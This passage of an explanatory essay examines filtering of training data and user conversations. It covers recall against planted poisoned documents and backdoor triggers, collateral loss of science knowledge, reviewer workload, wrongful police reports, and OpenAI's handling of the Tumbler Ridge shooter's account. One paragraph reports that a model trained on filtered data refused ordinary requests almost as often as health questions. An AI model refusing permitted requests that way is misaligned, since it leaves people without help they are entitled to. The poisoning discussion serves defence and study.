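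Most of these tests used random errors, which favour the argument. Real filters tend to miss documents that resemble each other, such as forum posts with no technical terms. Suppose 95% of the documents on teapot mending describe lacquer and 5% describe metal rivets. A filter that finds all of the first group and none of the second has a recall of 95%, but a model trained on the filtered data can still learn to rivet a teapot. Rathi and Radford ran one test with errors that were less random, training a large classifier on labels from a small, weak one. The large classifier was better than the weak one at classifying tokens but worse at classifying whole documents.

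### Planted documents and diffuse knowledge need different recall

If an attacker plants n documents and the corpus can safely contain T of them, the filter needs a recall of at least

1 − T/n

Suppose T is 100, the number of poisoned documents that failed to work in the poisoning study. The filter then needs 90% recall if the attacker plants 1,000 documents, and 99.9% if the attacker plants 100,000. The attacker chooses this number, n, and can also make the documents resemble harmless ones. To show by random sampling that fewer than 250 planted documents remained among 400 million, a developer would have to label about 4.8 million documents and find no planted ones.

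The defender has some advantages. Souly and colleagues note that the attacker must commit first, while the defender can inspect both the dataset and the finished model afterwards. Planted documents also have to repeat whatever the model is meant to learn from them. The hard part is finding the trigger. Once a developer knows it, an exact search can find every document that contains it.

Diffuse knowledge, such as medicine or Spanish, comes from many documents that each contribute a little. Missing a few more of them makes the model slightly more capable, and there is no known number of missed documents at which it suddenly becomes dangerous. A filter with 95% recall may therefore be useful against diffuse knowledge, even though it could be useless against an attack. But it still leaves 2,000 documents in the worked example, and a model probably learns more from its first 2,000 documents on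 a subject than from the next 2,000.

A single recipe lies somewhere between the two. A model may be able to learn it from only a few documents, as with a backdoor, but nobody has planted those documents and they may all use different words. None of these experiments shows how many copies of a recipe would have to be in the training data for a large model to learn it.

The weakest premise is that nobody can give the model the knowledge later. EleutherAI's filtered models answered questions almost as well as unfiltered ones when the prompt included the relevant passage, and Shilov and colleagues expect the same of their method. High recall in filtering training data is therefore most valuable when the hazardous text is hard to find elsewhere.

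### Lost science

A filter that removes one harmless document barely affects the model, but it can do a lot of damage if it removes a whole subject. In a second experiment, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. One filter removed the biology articles. A stricter one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, since these contain some biology. The table shows how much of the full training compute an unfiltered model would need to predict each kind of article as well as the filtered models do.

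| | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Culture, geography and history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove biology | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Remove biology and related subjects | 4% | 33% | 115% |
| Selective gradient masking | 1% | 62% | 95% |

The stricter filter reduced biology only from 5% to 4%, but it reduced medicine and related subjects from 93% to 33%. This is worthwhile only if a little remaining biology is very dangerous. Masking removed more biology and did less damage to the related subjects, but it made training on everything else slightly less efficient. Both filters improved the model's knowledge of culture, geography and history because other articles replaced the removed ones.

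Filtering tokens instead of documents also reduces these losses, because the harmless parts of a document stay in the corpus. Rathi and Radford removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens from the training data of models with 521 million parameters, and the most aggressive filters made the models worse at everything. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did. The document classifier had the higher F1 on its test set, 0.94 against 0.89 for the token classifier, so a higher F1 did not mean less damage.

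The cruder filter also caused false alarms after refusal training. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer others. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. The model trained with medical tokens hidden refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests.

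Filtering doesn't always cause losses this large. Anthropic's filter for text about weapons did not significantly lower scores on ordinary biology and chemistry. But an average can hide who is harmed, as it did with the dialects that C4's word list removed.

### Reviewers' time

When people check every flag, each false alarm takes time. A reviewer who spends a minute on each item with a probability near the 0.1% threshold would find a hazardous one about every 17 hours. Amazon's staff checked about 250 flagged images for each one they confirmed.

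Reviewers may also come to distrust the flags, as Axelsson expected of security officers, so lowering the threshold can cause misses. Suppose a detector flags 95% of hazardous items and reviewers recognise 95% of those, for a total recall of 90%. If the company lowers the threshold so that the detector flags 99%, but the longer queue leads reviewers to recognise only 80% of those, total recall falls to 79%. These figures are invented, but a company could measure the effect by adding known hazardous items to the queue.

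If the number of reviewers is fixed, their capacity may set the threshold, rather than the cost rule. The company would then do best to review the items with the highest expected harm, which are not always the ones most likely to be hazardous.

### People wrongly flagged

False alarms are most serious when the flagged item is a person's conversation. If a service with 100 million users wrongly reported one in 100,000 of them to the police, it would give the police the names of 1,000 innocent people.

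Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, warns in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) that low reporting standards could lead to police investigations of users "or worse". He also expects a duty to report would spread from chatbots to emails, text messages and stored documents, and would encourage companies to watch their users more closely. People who know that a company may report them might stop asking for help, a harm that would not appear in any count of false alarms.

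### The Tumbler Ridge account

OpenAI flagged an 18-year-old's ChatGPT account eight months before she killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI's ban of Canada school shooter's account raises scrutiny*, she killed her mother and a sibling at home, then shot dead an educator and five students at the school.

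O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that an automated system detected the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. People then reviewed the account to decide whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned it but did not report it, because the reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning". Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on anonymous sources, that the user had described gun violence scenarios and that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police.

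The flag was correct, since the account did break OpenAI's rules on violence. But deciding whether to call the police required predicting what the user would do. Many more people write about shootings than carry them out, so a detector with high precision for violent conversations can still have very low precision for future attackers.

Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 such users goes on to attack, and that a report to the police would prevent one attack in five. By the cost rule, reporting all of them is worthwhile only if an attack is about 50,000 times as bad as a false report. People would disagree about whether to accept that ratio when lives are at stake. In the real case, the chance that a report would have helped is also uncertain. The Straits Times reports that the police already knew of the attacker's mental health problems, and that guns they had once removed from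 her home were later returned.

OpenAI has defended its decision not to report the account, but it has also changed its criteria. It told the press that involving the police can distress young people and their families and may invade their privacy, a danger it called "over-enforcement" (quoted in MobileSyrup, 2026). In her letter, however, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the account if it discovered it today. The new criteria allow for a user who may be about to commit violence but never mentions a target, a method or a time. That change seems sensible, because the attack came eight months after the ban, and even a reviewer who had known the date in June 2025 might have hesitated to call it imminent.

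OpenAI has not said how many other accounts it would report under the new criteria, so outsiders can't tell how many innocent people it would report to the police for each real threat. The minister, Evan Solomon, said OpenAI would also apply the new standard to accounts it had flagged before, but according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, the company did not specifically confirm this. Reviewing those accounts would be a fairly easy way to find past misses, because OpenAI has already done the searching.

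After the ban, the attacker kept using ChatGPT through a second account, which OpenAI's system for detecting returning offenders missed. OpenAI found the account after the police released her name. Banning a user can therefore make later warning signs harder to find.

Critics disagree about which error OpenAI made. Tracy Vaillancourt, a Canadian professor who studies violence prevention, called the failure to report "a missed opportunity", though she acknowledged that protecting users' privacy is difficult. Cynthia Khoo, a human rights lawyer, warned against turning AI companies into a private surveillance wing of the police. Geist thinks reporting would have been better in hindsight, but that OpenAI should be judged on whether it had a sound process and followed it. He wants companies to publish their standards and the number of users they report each year. Outsiders would also need to know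 how many of those reports proved justified.

Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026) reports that victims' relatives, survivors, the provincial government and the school district have brought 41 lawsuits against OpenAI. The plaintiffs allege that two employees who reviewed the account considered the threat credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. If that is true, the miss occurred after their review, when the company applied its threshold.

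In November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the lawsuits. It argues that the First Amendment protects chatbot conversations and that it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to protect third parties. It also says none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that use fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November. Those dates run well past the ban, so the figures must include the second account. OpenAI's figures suggest that further monitoring might not have revealed the target, but the new criteria no longer depend on one.

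Outsiders cannot yet check either side's account of the conversations. British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share them (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). OpenAI has asked the court to keep the full history sealed, arguing that publication could harm the police investigation. The province and the school district want to black out only the sensitive parts of more than 29,000 messages. On 17 December, the judge is due to hear a newspaper publisher's request to open the records.
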